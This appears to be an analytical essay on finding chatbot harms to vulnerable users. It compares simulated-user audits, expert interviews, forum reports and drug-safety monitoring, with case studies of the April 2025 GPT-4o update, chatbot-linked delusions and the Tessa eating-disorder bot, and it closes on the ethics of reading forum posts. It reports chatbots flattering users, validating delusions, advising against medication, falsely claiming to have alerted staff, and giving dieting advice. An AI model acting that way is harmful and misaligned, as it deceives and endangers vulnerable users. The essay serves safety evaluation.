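To check the simulation, 27 doctors gave 491 ratings of single exchanges between a simulated user and a chatbot. In 80% of the ratings, they called the user's message broadly plausible or genuine. They also rated how concerning the chatbot's reply was. These ratings had a correlation of 0.49 between a doctor and the automated judge, and 0.41 between two doctors. The judge therefore agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither agreement was strong. Because each doctor saw one exchange at a time, the ratings can't establish whether an illness would develop as simulated over a whole conversation.

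The name SIM-VAIL refers to a loop in which the chatbot and the user make each other worse. A reviewer pointed out that rising scores alone don't prove this, since a chatbot might get worse as a conversation goes on, whatever the user writes. In response, the researchers rewrote the user message just before the first seriously concerning reply to make it calmer, and the new reply was much less concerning. They also replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and continued both versions of the conversation. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower in the safer version, and the difference was still 0.42 points four replies later.

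The chatbot responds to the user, and one better reply slightly improves later ones. The reverse effect, in which the chatbot's words make the user's condition worse, remains largely untested. The simulated user was instructed to keep pressing towards the same goal, and the researchers say its behaviour is hard to interpret.

The reviewer also objected that some people exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, and that the researchers had tested the models through programming interfaces, which lack the memory and personalisation of the consumer apps. The researchers agreed that ten turns is an important limitation and said the audit reveals a "risk floor". The kinds of failure they found are a minimum, since real users will run into others, but the failure rates could be higher or lower in ordinary use.

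A developer could simulate a month of use instead of ten turns. Each simulated user would return for dozens of conversations with the memory feature switched on, and the developer would write a timeline of how the user slept and ate in between. The timeline would still be guesswork, but community reports could make it better informed.

### What eating disorder experts expected

None of SIM-VAIL's simulated users had an eating disorder. For Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, the starting point was human expertise instead of simulation. They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates for 30 to 60 minutes each and sorted the risks they described into seven categories:

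- general advice about diet and health
- encouragement of disordered behaviour
- help with hiding symptoms
- images or text that idealise thinness
- reinforcement of negative beliefs about oneself
- too much attention to the body
- stereotypes about who gets eating disorders

Several of these risks come from answers that most testers would rate highly. One clinician said a doughnut might be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. She had also warned the developers of a digital tool against relaxation exercises that direct attention to the stomach or thighs. A tester checking for accuracy and kindness would probably approve such an exercise.

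Existing tests can define their categories in ways that exclude these risks. Winecoff and Klyman point out that the first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, had a category for eating disorders but left out dieting advice and negative body image. A model could therefore do well in that category while giving harmful diet advice.

The experts anticipated the content of the calorie post, since their study lists calorie estimates for food under general health advice. A developer who had read the study could have tested for them. But the study's categories cover which content is dangerous, not when a particular product will produce it. To predict that a chatbot would follow an instruction for months and then break it in a table of dinners, the experts would have needed to know how its memory worked and what the next update would change.

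The experts also disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful, so developers can't turn every category into a simple scoring rule. Winecoff and Klyman did not systematically test any models. They began recruiting through their own networks and chose people for professional expertise, partly because they feared that discussing upsetting chatbot conversations could harm people with eating disorders. At least one interviewee spoke from personal experience, describing 19 years without a diagnosis or treatment. Even so, clinicians mostly know about patients who reach them, while a recovery forum may include people who never see a clinician.

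### Estimating what both methods missed

A developer could measure how much the two methods' findings overlap to estimate how many failures neither has found. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

In an invented example, communities find 60 types of failure, red-teamers find 80, and 24 types are on both lists. The red-teamers found 24 of the communities' 60, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the types that exist, the total is 80 / 0.4 = 200. The two lists contain 116 different types (60 + 80 − 24), so an estimated 84 remain unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes the total uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 150 to 245.

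The main assumption is independence, meaning that red-teamers are as likely to find a failure that communities have found as one that communities have missed. This would be false if some failures were easier for everyone to find. In the next example, the two lists are the same size as before, but some types of failure are conspicuous and others are obscure.

| | Conspicuous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
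| Types that exist | 50 | 275 | 325 |
| Found by communities | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Found by red-teamers | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Found by both | 20 | 4 | 24 |

The estimate is still 200, although 325 types of failure exist and 209 are unseen. The conspicuous failures make the overlap large, so the developer thinks the lists are more complete than they are. Red-teamers who take ideas from the forums before the comparison also increase the overlap, which misleads the developer in the same way.

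The estimate is instead too high if each method tends to find what the other misses. Suppose 200 types exist, but communities mostly find failures that build up over weeks and red-teamers mostly find ones that appear within minutes. The lists might then share only 12 types, giving an estimate of 60 × 80 / 12 = 400. SIM-VAIL's results for OCD and psychosis suggest that this bias is real, but some failures are surely easy for both methods to find, so a developer wouldn't know whether the estimate was too high or too low.

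Mistaken reports also inflate the estimate. If 20 of the communities' 60 types turned out not to exist, and red-teamers had found none of those 20, the corrected total would be 40 × 80 / 24, or about 133. Defining types narrowly also raises the estimate, because it shrinks the overlap between the lists. "Gives calorie numbers after a request not to" might appear on both lists, while "gives calorie numbers in tables, months after a request not to" might appear only on the communities' list.

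For a useful comparison, staff would define the failure types in advance, confirm the reports before comparing them, and keep the two teams from seeing each other's findings until both lists were final. Both lists would also have to cover the same version of the chatbot. Rowe and colleagues' comparison with the MIT risk taxonomy can't provide the numbers because neither of its lists consists of confirmed failures.

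Another problem is that some types of failure have no chance of appearing on one of the lists. If nobody posts about a type of failure and no tester imagines it, the overlap contains no information about it. Developers should therefore treat the estimated 84 unseen types as a reason to keep looking, not as a count of what is left.

### What drug safety suggests

Drug companies and regulators have a similar problem. Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, and trial participants differ from the people who later take the drug. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals*, a review of research on social media and drug safety, says 10,000 participants are needed to detect a side effect that occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 people. By the detection formula, a trial of that size would have only a 63% chance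 of including at least one case, even if the side effect occurred in exactly one in 10,000 people. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 participants.

Between 2014 and 2017, the European project WEB-RADR investigated whether social media could help find drug safety problems. Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, analysed more than 6 million Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs. They tested whether standard statistical methods, most of which look for side effects mentioned unusually often with a particular drug, would have found known safety problems early. The known problems came from two lists, one of 200 previously validated safety signals and one of 62 changes to US drug labels. For comparison, the researchers ran the same methods on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database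 of reported side effects.

| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 200 signals (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Accuracy on the 62 label changes | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| Signals found early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes found early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

On social media, the methods did no better than chance at telling real problems from false ones. The 31 early finds are weak evidence, because a system that raised alarms at random would also be right some of the time. Caster and colleagues concluded that companies and regulators should not let this kind of broad search take away from their other safety work.

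Part of the failure may be due to the software. A later review of 60 studies, *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, criticises the project for finding side effects mainly by matching strings of text, a very basic method even then, and argues that this severely weakens the conclusion. Language models would probably recognise far more descriptions of side effects, but they would not change who posts.

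WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report* does list "skin discomfort", "drug tolerance" and "elevated mood" as "hot spots" where social media might help. These are subjects rather than forums, so they don't show that specialised communities work better than Twitter. Patients can feel all three but may not think them worth a doctor's appointment. Many chatbot harms are like this too, including the calorie numbers that stayed in someone's mind.

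The French study *Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums* found that patients' forum posts contained less information than official reports but more unexpected reactions. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared a patient review site with the US regulator's database for two drugs. People on the site were younger. For one drug, a cholesterol medicine, 2.5% of the site's reviews described serious muscle pain, compared with 38.2% of the official reports. A chatbot developer who relied on a forum might likewise hear about many surprising failures but few of the most serious ones.

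The comparison with drugs is too pessimistic about checking individual reports. A patient who reports a headache can rarely prove that a drug caused it, so drug researchers need many reports and a statistical test. A chatbot developer can try to reproduce a failure from a single detailed post the same day. WEB-RADR's poor results are therefore a strong argument against waiting for the number of reports on a forum to rise, but a much weaker argument against reading individual posts for ideas to test.

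WEB-RADR also built a phone app that lets patients and health workers report side effects directly to regulators. In the three European countries that adopted it, few reports came through the app compared with other routes, and they were slightly less complete. But their clinical quality was close to that of conventional reports, and some helped uncover real safety problems. A similar channel for chatbots could let users attach the conversation, which would give the developer more information than most forum posts.

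## Failures that users reported after release

After users report a failure, the developer needs to know why its own tests missed it, because each reason needs a different fix. The invented calorie post could illustrate any of four reasons.

| Why testing missed the failure | How this could have happened with the calorie post | What might prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for it | No test included a request to leave out calorie numbers | A new test |
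| The test was unrealistic | A tester made the request and checked only the next reply | Longer tests, with memory switched on |
| Someone overruled a warning | A tester saw the numbers return, and a manager released the update anyway | A rule about who can stop a release |
| The system changed after testing | The chatbot passed in spring, and a later update shortened its stored summaries | Repeating the tests after every change |

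More than one reason can apply to the same failure. If a manager overruled a warning, the company already had the information, and public complaints mainly make it harder to ignore. Where the other three reasons apply, staff can learn something new from a community report.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. Four days later, the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had passed its checks.

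OpenAI had run offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who had chatted with the model said it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the new version because the test users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

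Two of the four reasons therefore apply. Nobody had a launch test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release despite its testers' unease. The A/B test was realistic because it involved real users, but it measured whether they liked the replies, not how the replies affected them.

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss this version's sycophancy. If that is right, staff had identified the problem before the release, and a new test would not have helped much unless someone had the authority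 to act on the result.

OpenAI does not say that it red-teamed this update. It red-teams its most advanced models and those that introduce risky new features, and it may not have counted a personality change as either. The case is therefore not evidence that red-teaming fails to find sycophancy.

#### Why approval misled and complaints helped

In the last stage of training, several signals score the model's answers, and the kinds of answer that score higher become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' approval thus helped to cause the problem in training and then helped to hide it in the A/B test. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI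 promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

An A/B test also averages over all participants, which can conceal harm to a small group. At OpenAI's later estimate of 0.07%, a hypothetical test group of 100,000 would include about 70 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the update had harmed all of them and made every one switch from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall approval would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points. The drop would probably have been smaller, because some of them would still have approved.

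Complaints were more informative than thumbs-up ratings, which apply to a single reply, because someone who writes a post can describe a pattern and explain why an agreeable answer was a bad one. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) mentions a Reddit screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to praise someone for coming off medication. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions that night.

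OpenAI credits user feedback and its own monitoring with revealing ChatGPT's flattery, and does not mention communities of at-risk users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, one of whom had mockingly tested it with an absurd business idea. The case supports reading ordinary product forums, because people who find flattery irritating may expose a fault that is dangerous mainly to people who welcome it.

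Some of these complaints predated the update. eWeek describes Reddit threads, with thousands of upvotes, about ChatGPT's eagerness to please after an earlier update on March 27. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces a similar complaint from April 18. Users had been right about when the flattery began, but OpenAI restored the late March version, so the rollback removed only the worst of it. Although Altman, the company's chief executive, had just said publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

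### Delusions before and after the Reddit thread

In spring 2025, a thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis" attracted attention on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about the product. DailyAI's *ChatGPT Is Making People Think They’re Gods and Their Families Are Terrified* (2025) reports that relatives wrote that their loved ones had come to see ChatGPT as a divine being or a spiritual guide. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* summarises Rolling Stone's interviews with some of those affected.

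Other people had reported similar cases earlier, though not in public. The technology news site Gizmodo used a public records request to obtain 93 complaints about ChatGPT that people had sent to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Most were about other matters, such as subscriptions, but one from March 2025 described a delusional breakdown.

| Date | Event | Source |
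|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard warns that chatbots could induce delusions in people prone to psychosis | Pierre and colleagues |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's leaders receive a wave of puzzling emails from users, and Altman asks colleagues to look into them | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| March 2025 | A parent tells the FTC that ChatGPT is advising a delusional son not to take his medication | Gizmodo |
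| April 2025 | ChatGPT gains memory across conversations, and OpenAI releases and withdraws the sycophantic update | *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* |
| By May 9, 2025 | The r/ChatGPT thread and Rolling Stone's interviews are public | DailyAI |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which validates users less and pushes back against delusions | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| October 2025 | Another update makes the model better at recognising distress | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
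| Late 2025 | Psychiatrists publish one of the first clinical case reports | Pierre and colleagues |

OpenAI's leaders had already received warning signs by email, but the Reddit thread was easier to understand. The emails came from thrilled users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. A single email like this might have looked like eccentric fan mail. In the thread, relatives described both such conversations and what had happened to the family.

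The parent who complained to the FTC could also see the harm, but could not find a phone number for OpenAI. Another complaint concerned conversations in early April 2025 in which ChatGPT falsely said it had alerted human staff. ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks the same false assurance weeks later. The public learned of the complaints only because a journalist asked, and Gizmodo could not verify them.

The thread probably helped most by making scattered cases recognisable as a pattern. Families that had thought their experience unique could now search for a name and find others, and so could journalists. How much the thread influenced OpenAI is less clear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries list online reports among the things that helped the company connect the cases, along with the emails, the failed April update and a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In part of that study, 981 people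 used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems gave a talk to colleagues about protecting vulnerable users. Some colleagues told him afterwards about the difficult experiences of their own relatives and friends.

Later coverage can make the early evidence look larger than it was. DailyAI and Tangermann both retell Rolling Stone's interviews. The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns*, an AI-generated incident record, is based on Reddit posts and the same Rolling Stone article. A developer who counted all of these separately would count some families several times. In an August 2025 article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), an official of the American Psychological Association still described the evidence as a lot of anecdotes.

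#### What the thread's title got wrong

The title claimed that these people had psychosis and that ChatGPT induced it, but the evidence establishes neither. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) explains that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, and most reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that psychosis can also include. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that research had not yet ruled out the possibility that users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said.

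Even complete chat logs may not show what caused a user's delusion. Pierre and colleagues reviewed the logs of a patient who believed she could communicate with her dead brother, and found that GPT-4o had encouraged the belief. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. Three months later she relapsed while using GPT-5, although she found it much harder to manipulate. By then she had stopped taking antipsychotic medication and was again sleeping too little.

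The 2025 updates do not explain every case. In KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, Rolling Stone's reporter describes a husband who started using a chatbot around 2023 and changed within weeks. If the date is right, this happened before GPT-4o existed.

A developer could have acted on the thread without resolving any of this. ChatGPT shouldn't tell someone with a delusion to stop taking medication, whether or not it causes psychosis, and staff can test whether it gives that advice.

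OpenAI missed the problem mainly because nobody there was looking for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress. The company's standard safety tests did not cover psychosis or mania until October 2025. Short tests would also not have reflected long conversations, in which ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken.

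### How Tessa changed after its trial

Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered until 2023, is the clearest case of a system that changed after testing. Researchers built it to deliver a prevention programme to women at risk of an eating disorder and wrote its replies in advance.

The researchers' early checks of Tessa worked well. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* how seven reviewers read its transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020, covering 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. They found that Tessa praised users too readily. When people wrote that they could think of nothing good about themselves, it told them to keep recognising their great qualities, and it congratulated someone who had felt best about her body when she was underweight. The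 researchers replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and wrote separate replies to negative comments. They then found only minor errors in the 26,305 lines that users wrote from March 10, 2020, onward. The reading took at most 60 hours.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a separate randomised trial with 700 participants, of whom 352 used Tessa and 348 went on a waiting list (MDedge). Concerns about weight and body image fell further in the Tessa group at both three and six months (HMP Global Learning Network, 2022).

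The trial's result applied to the scripted chatbot and to women at high risk who, as far as the researchers could tell, did not yet have an eating disorder. But in 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could produce replies that nobody had written or checked. In 2023 NEDA announced that it was closing its helpline and promoted Tessa as a resource, which was likely to attract people who were already ill. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the new feature, but NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the association about it.

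*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to respond to the tone of users' messages. Such an algorithm can pick the wrong prewritten reply, but it cannot produce dieting advice that isn't in the script.

#### Who exposed the problem

The first known complaint came in October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder organisation, had screenshots in which Tessa encouraged her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. NEDA passed them on, and the wording soon disappeared. Cass later said the wording had been part of the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead Tessa's development, denied that her team had written it. According to Cass, NEDA reported another unsuitable answer in early 2023. Cass said the generative feature had produced this one and that it dealt with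 the answer right away. NEDA's chief executive said she did not know which incident Cass meant. If Cass's account is right, the generative feature kept running after Cass corrected that answer.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa and received weight-loss advice. She described the conversation on social media. Maxwell told Fortune (2023) that NEDA officials at first publicly called her account a lie, then deleted that post after she sent them screenshots. A psychologist, Alexis Conason, reproduced the problem. NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours of receiving Maxwell's screenshots. KSHB reports that Fitzsimmons-Craft reviewed the conversation and concluded that Tessa seemed to be adding AI-generated advice to the original programme.

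Of these cases, Tessa is the strongest argument for taking a single community report seriously. Maxwell pointed out that the advice would sound harmless to most people, but her own history made the danger obvious to her. One detailed account that another person could reproduce was enough to justify withdrawing the chatbot.

But Maxwell and Ostroff were both professionals who used their own names and kept screenshots. An anonymous member of a recovery forum might have been accused of lying and got no further. Repeating the developers' earlier transcript review after the upgrade, at about ten hours a month, would also have had a good chance of finding the dieting advice without any complaint.

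### A support group's reports in 2026

The closest equivalent from 2026, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, is based on reports to the Human Line Project, a support group, but does not trace any of them to a developer's fix. The group collected the reports through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026, removed identifying details and passed them to researchers at King's College London. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, the researchers had 95 accounts from chatbot users and 90 from people who knew a user.

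Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the 185 accounts clearly described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. They agreed only moderately on both questions (Cohen's kappa of 0.52). Many accounts were brief, and nobody could verify a diagnosis. The researchers call their findings preliminary signal detection, which means they are a reason to investigate further.

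Only 86 reports gave a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. The study mentions the sycophantic update, the new memory feature and the growing use of chatbots as possible reasons. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it can't account for six months of cases, although the sycophantic March version stayed in use for longer. The dates may also cluster in this period because the group's form opened in August 2025, when the subject was in the news, and people with a recent experience may have been more likely to fill it in.

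The study came about a year too late to serve as an early warning, but its details are useful for designing tests. The median length of use was 12 months among the 64 reports that gave one. The most common theme in the delusions was that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 47 of the 102 cases. A developer could therefore test how a chatbot responds to that belief after months of conversation. Users may also leave things out of their own accounts. Relatives and friends mentioned isolation far more often than users did, a gap of 54 percentage points, though the form for relatives asked about it directly.

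Researchers have already built tests that developers can use for this kind of failure. *The Psychogenic Machine* (September 2025) simulated conversations in which a chatbot might reinforce a delusion, and *DelusionEval* (2026) also measures delusion-linked behaviour. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from the posting histories of Reddit users who had described delusions. As these simulated users talked to a chatbot, their delusion-related language increased much more than that of simulated users based on people from unrelated forums. The experiment did not measure changes in real people's beliefs, but it shows that forum posts can make a test more realistic as well as suggest what to test.

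### When testers came first, or users were wrong

Researchers found some of these dangers years before the cases of 2025. In 2020 OpenAI let other companies build on its language model, including the maker of the companion app Replika. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that distressed Replika users described their reliance on the app in online forums, writing that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts.

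OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, but OpenAI had no standard test for emotional reliance until October 2025. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, three years before the failed GPT-4o update. Outside researchers also tested for problems with delusions, and Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a Stanford study in which chatbots validated delusional beliefs instead of challenging them.

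Testers have a particular advantage when the people affected by a failure can't see it. For example, outside testers found that parental alerts were missing from ChatGPT's teen version. Parents who don't know about a conversation can't notice that an alert about it is missing.

Communities can also be confidently wrong, as many GPT-4o users were about the newer models' supposed loss of empathy.

From about the beginning of April 2025, a wave of GPT-4o users reported that their chatbots had "awakened". Adele Lopez, who looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts for CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), found that some of these users later took the claim back. One apologised for earlier posts and said none of their claims had been accurate. Another had believed for six months that a chatbot might be conscious, until responses from a different company's newer model challenged the story. These retractions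 don't settle whether a chatbot could be conscious, and the second relied partly on responses from other chatbots, which may have been just as sycophantic.

The posts were still good evidence of how GPT-4o was responding to people. A developer who dismissed them as fantasy would have missed one of the earliest public signs of the problem, about a month before the press covered the r/ChatGPT thread.

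## Consent and duties to the people whose posts are read

Researchers have collected millions of posts from Reddit users who, unlike the people who sent their accounts to the Human Line Project, did not volunteer them. Most of these users will never learn that a researcher or developer read what they wrote.

### Reasons to read without asking

The simplest argument for reading posts without asking for consent is that they are public. *What can we learn about the psychiatric diagnostic categories*, a machine-learning study of people's accounts of mental illness, takes this argument furthest, claiming that people who post on an open forum understand that anyone can read and analyse their words, and so implicitly consent by posting. It also calls the risk negligible, because the researchers recorded no usernames and automatically removed every word that did not describe symptoms.

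Removing those details lowers the risk, but the claim about consent is weak. People talking on a bus know that strangers can hear them, but most would still object to a stranger taking notes.

A better argument is that asking everyone is often impossible. *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health* (Lobban, Caton and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to get consent for a study of seven UK mental health forums. Where members had not freely agreed to research when they signed up, the organisations running the forums emailed them an invitation. Only about 4.8% agreed, and the method did not work in large forums. A developer that read only the posts of people who had agreed would see fragments of conversations and probably miss people too unwell to answer an email.

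Asking for consent can also be intrusive. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, did not seek consent because that would have meant contacting people, many of them minors, about sensitive things they had disclosed.

Reading a post may prevent serious harm. *How People With a Bipolar Disorder Diagnosis Talk About Personal Recovery* acknowledges that some forum members may object and that people post to get support or share information, not to supply data, but concludes that a better understanding of recovery justified the study. A developer can make a similar argument if reading one post might lead it to stop a chatbot from giving dieting advice to thousands of ill people. But the argument depends on the developer acting on what it learns, because collecting thousands of posts about relapse and changing nothing would be an intrusion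 without good reason.

### Reasons not to

Members of these forums write for one another. In June 2024 a UK-based team published a paper about receiving a diagnosis of schizophrenia, based on posts from r/schizophrenia. The forum required moderators' approval for all research, and the team had not asked for it. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) reports that members objected to the lack of consent and feared that readers might identify them. A moderator explained that the intrusion was worse because people who struggle with paranoia find it hard to speak even semi-anonymously. The researchers had ethical approval, but they apologised and retracted the paper in December 2024.

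The rule made clear what members expected, and the researchers could easily have sent the moderators a short message, even though a forum cannot forbid people to read what it publishes.

A developer that studies these posts has more power over their writers than a university does. It can change a chatbot that a writer relies on or close her account, and if she sues, it may use her old posts against her. It also profits from the product that her complaint helps to improve. She gets some benefit in return if the company fixes the problem and she still uses the chatbot.

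Another objection is that reading the posts can harm the forum as a whole. A recovery forum is valuable partly because people can speak there without a doctor, a parent or a company listening, and members can lose that even if nobody ever identifies them. Lobban and colleagues warn that people who feel unsafe may leave, in which case the developer would also lose their reports.

### Contextual integrity

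The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, for example, but not to an employer. Under this theory, someone can misuse information even if it was never secret.

In *When research is the context*, Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak turn the theory into four questions about any use of social media data: who receives the data, what kind of data it is, what the purpose is, and under what conditions it is shared, such as with or without consent.

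In the invented post about calorie numbers, the writer told other people in recovery about a setback and asked whether anyone else had noticed the problem since the update. If the developer's safety staff read the post to find out whether the update caused the failure, they are an unexpected audience, but their purpose is close to hers. If the marketing team reads it to learn what brings anxious users back to the app, their purpose conflicts with hers, even though the post is just as public.

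The theory is harder to apply when people disagree about which setting's norms apply. Reddit as a whole has a norm of open speech, while a forum about one illness may work more like a support group. A group's norms can also be harmful. A group that encourages starvation may want outsiders to stay away, but that alone is a poor reason for a developer not to look at its public posts.

### What users accept

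In 2018 Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes published an exploratory survey of 268 people with public Twitter accounts, recruited through a website for paid online tasks. Before taking the survey, 61% had not known that researchers used tweets, which undercuts the idea that posting in public is implicit consent. Respondents' comfort with this use depended heavily on what the researchers did.

| What happens to the person's tweet | Share who would be uncomfortable |
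|---|---|
| Only a computer program analyses it | 17% |
| It is one of millions in the study | 21% |
| Researchers quote it anonymously | 26% |
| A researcher reads it | 37% |
| It is one of a few dozen in the study | 47% |
| Researchers quote it with the username | 56% |
| Researchers use it after the person has deleted it | 64% |
| Nobody tells the person about the study | 67% |

About 65% of respondents said that researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission. Yet only 29% would have opted out of all academic research if they could, and another 25% said it would depend. Many people evidently want to be asked even though they would say yes.

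The survey covered only tweets in general and their use by academic researchers. Gilbert and colleagues studied a situation closer to a chatbot developer's. In September 2020 they showed 403 American Reddit users 35 short scenarios each, varying the four elements at random, and asked them to rate how appropriate each use of their data was from 0 to 100.

| Element | Highest average | Lowest average | Closest to a developer reading forums |
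|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Psychology researchers (60) | Law enforcement (51) | Technology companies (55) |
| Purpose | Combating online harassment (63) | Predicting sexuality (49) | Improving user experience (60) or assessing mental health (55) |
| Data | Votes on posts (59) | Direct messages (53) | Posts on sensitive topics (57) |
| Conditions | Consent beforehand (62) | Never being told (51) | Usually never being told (51) |

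Consent mattered most, both on Reddit and in parallel surveys about Instagram and dating apps. Reddit users rated technology companies about the same as advertisers. Users disagreed strongly, with standard deviations of around 30 points, so an average score near 50 means they were divided rather than indifferent.

Consent may matter less when people distrust the recipient or the purpose. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 people each rated 30 scenarios about sharing chatbot conversations. According to the summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), ratings depended especially on who would receive the conversations and why. Consent and anonymity raised the ratings but did not fully make up for a sensitive combination of recipient and purpose. So a developer with permission to read chats for safety research could still lose its users' trust by sharing them for another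 purpose.

There is less evidence from people closer to the at-risk groups. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* describes a 2016 focus-group study in which 26 Twitter users, some with a past diagnosis of depression, discussed using public tweets to monitor depression in the population. They broadly supported this monitoring if researchers hid people's identities, but feared the stigma of being wrongly labelled. In *#BeSeen*, a UK study of young people's views on self-harm images and research, most responses about sharing posts were positive, though most participants stressed that researchers should get consent.

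Forum users' behaviour seems to fit these answers. Lobban and colleagues announced their research on the open forums they studied and offered to remove anyone's posts on request. Nobody asked for removal, and one user wrote that the project's detailed website was reassuring. When the moderators of r/schizophrenia learned about the paper about their forum, they polled members on how to handle future research requests, and the forum kept its approval rule. It also introduced a tag that members could display to opt out of research, but the moderators dropped it because nobody used it.

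Few people refuse when they have the chance, but it is hard to tell whether the rest agree. Some will have missed the announcement or already left, and someone with paranoia may not want a tag that draws attention to them. None of these studies asked people with eating disorders, or people attached to a chatbot, how they would feel about a chatbot's developer reading their posts.

### The consent reasoning behind the Reddit harm study

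Rowe and colleagues, who searched 5.7 million Reddit posts, acknowledge that public availability and permissive licensing do not amount to implicit consent. They proceed without ethics board review, citing a consensus among these boards that research on public, pseudonymous data without identifying details does not require such review.

The study did not need a board's approval, but that doesn't explain why it was acceptable to use the posts without their writers' consent. The researchers paraphrased their examples, released summaries instead of original posts, and used an AI service that does not train on the data. These precautions reduce the harm the study could cause, but the writers still had not consented. The researchers could have argued that asking for consent was impossible and that the likely benefits justified going ahead. Readers could then have judged whether the benefits were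 large enough.

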